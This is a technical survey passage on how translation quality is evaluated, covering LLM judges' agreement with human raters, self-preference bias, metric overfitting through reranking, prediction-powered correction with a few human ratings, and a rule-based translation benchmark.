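The evidence that model judges match human raters comes mostly from languages with plenty of ratings. Hada, Gumma and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?*, compared GPT-4 with about 20,000 human judgements in eight languages and found that it tended to give higher scores than people did. They warned that checks by native speakers were therefore especially important for low-resource languages and non-Latin scripts. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the size of its error is no longer a guide to current models. In *UPDESH* (2025), a project to generate training data for 13 Indian languages, people and model judges still differed on fluency, where a native speaker's reaction matters most. In ITEM, the best judge of both translations and summaries had a correlation of only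 0.290 with the raters.

For some languages, a developer can't find out how good the judge is. Garland and Berger had no ratings for translation into Northern Sámi, and neither of them reads the language. They took 2,000 passages from the contest's training material, assumed that half were free of errors, and damaged the rest by changing punctuation, adding or removing random words, and inserting pieces of the source. They acknowledge that this is not equivalent to real ratings. A judge could get a perfect score by spotting stray English words and still miss an ungrammatical ending or a wrong word that fits the sentence.

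*XQ-MEval* found that metrics give higher scores in some languages than in others for translations of equal quality. A quality cut-off chosen for German could therefore let seriously flawed Sinhala translations through.

### Self-preference and gaming

A language-model judge can favour its own text. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) measured this bias as the difference between the rank a model gave its own translations and the average rank other judges gave them, divided by the number of models. If others rank a model tenth of 20 and it ranks itself fifth, the bias is 25%. When used as general-purpose judges, five of six models favoured their own translations, with biases from 10% for Qwen 3.7 Plus to 28% for Gemma 4. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite bias, at -8%.

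The results in *Hy-MT3* may show a judge favoring its own output. TransRubric, which averages the scores of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and another model, ranked DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in its slower reasoning mode as the best translator overall, with 94.1 points against 92.1 for the runner-up. GEMBA, a judge that used a different model, ranked it fourth. However, the top four were within 0.6 points of each other on GEMBA, and the two judges have different instructions, so self-preference may not be the cause. A developer can reduce the risk by choosing a judge unrelated to the systems being compared.

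Developers can also optimize a system for the metric that will score it. One way is reranking, in which a system produces many candidate translations and keeps the one with the highest automatic score. Kocmi and colleagues warned that their 2025 automatic ranking might favour systems that used reranking. If the candidates' true quality has a standard deviation of 5 points and the metric adds random errors with the same standard deviation, the highest-scoring of 100 candidates will score about 18 points above average, but its true quality will be only about 9 points above average. The rest is error, because candidates that the metric overrates are more likely to come first.

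Training a system on the metric's scores, as the developers of Shy-hunyuan-MT did, has a similar effect and can teach the system to produce whatever the metric overrates. Lavie recalculated the 2025 system-level results on a selection of systems to examine the effect of those that had optimized for metrics:

| Metric | All systems | Selected systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25 (trained) | 0.711 | 0.756 |
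| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 |

Trained metrics improved, while overlap metrics hardly changed. BLEU and chrF therefore probably did well in 2025 partly because developers had optimized for other metrics. If developers started training on chrF, it would lose this advantage.

### Correcting automatic scores with a few human ones

Developers don't have to choose between people and programs. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, propose prediction-powered evaluation, in which a metric scores every passage and people rate a small sample to measure how wrong the metric is. For one passage, let $\Delta Y$ be system A's human score minus system B's, and $\Delta F$ the same difference in metric scores. People rate $L$ passages and leave $U$ unrated. The estimated difference between the systems is

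$$\hat{\delta} = \frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{\text{unrated}} \Delta F_j + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{rated}} (\Delta Y_j - \lambda\,\Delta F_j)$$

The first part comes from the metric's scores on the unrated passages, and the rest is a correction from the rated ones. The weight $\lambda$ determines how much the metric counts. When $\lambda$ is 0, the estimate uses only the human ratings.

Here is an invented example with $\lambda = 1$ and four rated passages:

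| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, A minus B | 2 | -4 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Metric, A minus B | 7 | 0 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Correction | -5 | -4 | -4 | -3 | -4 |

On the four passages that people rated, A leads by an average of 5 points on the metric but only 1 in the human ratings, so the metric overrates A by about 4 points. Suppose that A leads by an average of 7 points on the metric across 1,000 unrated passages. The corrected estimate of its lead is then 7 - 4 = 3 points. The human ratings alone give a lower estimate because A happened to do worse than usual on those four passages, as its smaller lead on the metric there indicates. The corrected estimate would also change much less if people rated a different four passages, because the corrections range only from -5 to -3, while the differences in human ratings range from -4 to 6.

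Real metrics are far less regular than this one. With many unrated passages and the best choice of $\lambda$, a metric saves a share of the human ratings roughly equal to the square of the correlation between $\Delta Y$ and $\Delta F$. A correlation of 0.7 saves about half the ratings, and 0.5 saves a quarter. If the 0.290 correlation of ITEM's best judge also held for score differences, the judge would save only 8%. The method therefore helps least in the languages where human ratings are hardest to get.

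Gao and colleagues tested the method on six sets of WMT ratings by repeatedly drawing 20 to 200 rated passages and 800 whose ratings they hid. They calculated 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true difference 95% of the time. Intervals based only on GEMBA's scores contained it about 30% of the time, because thousands of scores make an average precise without removing its bias. Intervals that included the human correction contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human ratings alone. Even BLEU narrowed the intervals slightly, though MetricX, a trained metric, narrowed them much more.

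The correction works only if the rated passages resemble the unrated ones. WMT's 2025 organisers had people rate only the half of the texts that systems had translated most differently. This finds differences between systems efficiently, but a correction from those texts might be wrong for the others. A random sample avoids the problem. With very small samples, the usual significance test can also report too many false differences. Gao and colleagues offer a more reliable test that randomly flips the signs of the score differences. No version of the method can remove a mistake that all the raters make, because it estimates the scores people would have given.

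### One checkable rule per text

The Last Translation Benchmark, which Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues released in September 2026, collects human judgement before a system translates anything. Its first version has 3,456 items in 109 languages, each with a correct translation and one or more rules for recognizing a bad one. One item asks for a Czech translation of "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated "nurses" as *sestry*, a feminine word, although holders of a men's record must be men. The contributor's translation uses *zdravotníci* ("medical workers", masculine), and the rule forbids *sestra* or anything similar.

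A language model then checks each translation against the rule. A general-purpose judge may overlook the nurses' gender for the same reason the translating model did, but a judge with the rule in its prompt only has to look for the wrong word. The contributors tested their items on up to ten translation systems, and an item qualified only if all but two of the systems failed it and the human translation passed. Another contributor fluent in both languages reviewed the item for fairness.

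To compare the rules with other methods, 22 people scored translations of 317 items, first without seeing the rules and then with them. These are results for the human translations and four of the systems, with Gemma 4 both as the rule checker and as a general-purpose judge:

| Translator | Passes all rules | Judge | COMETKiwi | People, without rules | People, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
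| Human | 99.1% | 78.3 | 60.4 | 81.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.7% | 83.4 | 64.6 | 77.0 | 68.1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 14.8% | 83.1 | 66.5 | 63.7 | 52.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 6.7% | 77.2 | 67.0 | 52.9 | 39.5 |
| Google Translate | 2.9% | 61.8 | 69.8 | 39.4 | 27.7 |

COMETKiwi ranked these five in the reverse of the raters' order. The judge scored Qwen's and GPT's translations about 20 points higher than people did, but not the human translations. Generous scoring therefore remains a problem on texts chosen to be difficult for current models. Across the seven translators that people rated, the average rank correlation with the raters' order was 0.91 for rule checking, 0.35 for judges and 0.16 for metrics. Rule checking also reduced Gemma 4's preference for its own translations from 28% to 9%.

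The human translations had an advantage because the same person wrote the translation and the rule. But raters ranked them first even before seeing any rules, so the advantage doesn't explain the whole result. Seeing the rules widened the gap, either because the rules revealed errors that raters had missed or because they led raters to treat small faults as large ones.

Models can't yet write translation rules as useful as human ones. When Zouhar and colleagues gave models human-written rules before translating, the average pass rate rose from 7% to 90%. With rules the models wrote, it reached only 13%. A model won't write a rule about a detail it doesn't notice, such as that the nurses in a text are men.

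A translation can pass a rule and still be wrong. For example, a Czech version that used *zdravotníci* but turned the men's record into a women's record would pass. The items are also deliberately made unusually hard, so a pass rate of 44% doesn't mean that Gemini fails on most ordinary sentences. The benchmark is better suited to finding what a system gets wrong than to estimating how well it serves a typical user.

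It saves work mainly because people write each rule only once. With human scores, developers normally have to rate the older systems again whenever they add a new one, whereas checking a thousand translations against a rule costs about a dollar. Contributors do the work instead, and every item needs two people who know both languages. Telugu appears in 299 items and German in 354, but Hausa appears in only 40, Yoruba in 10, and 31 other languages in one each.
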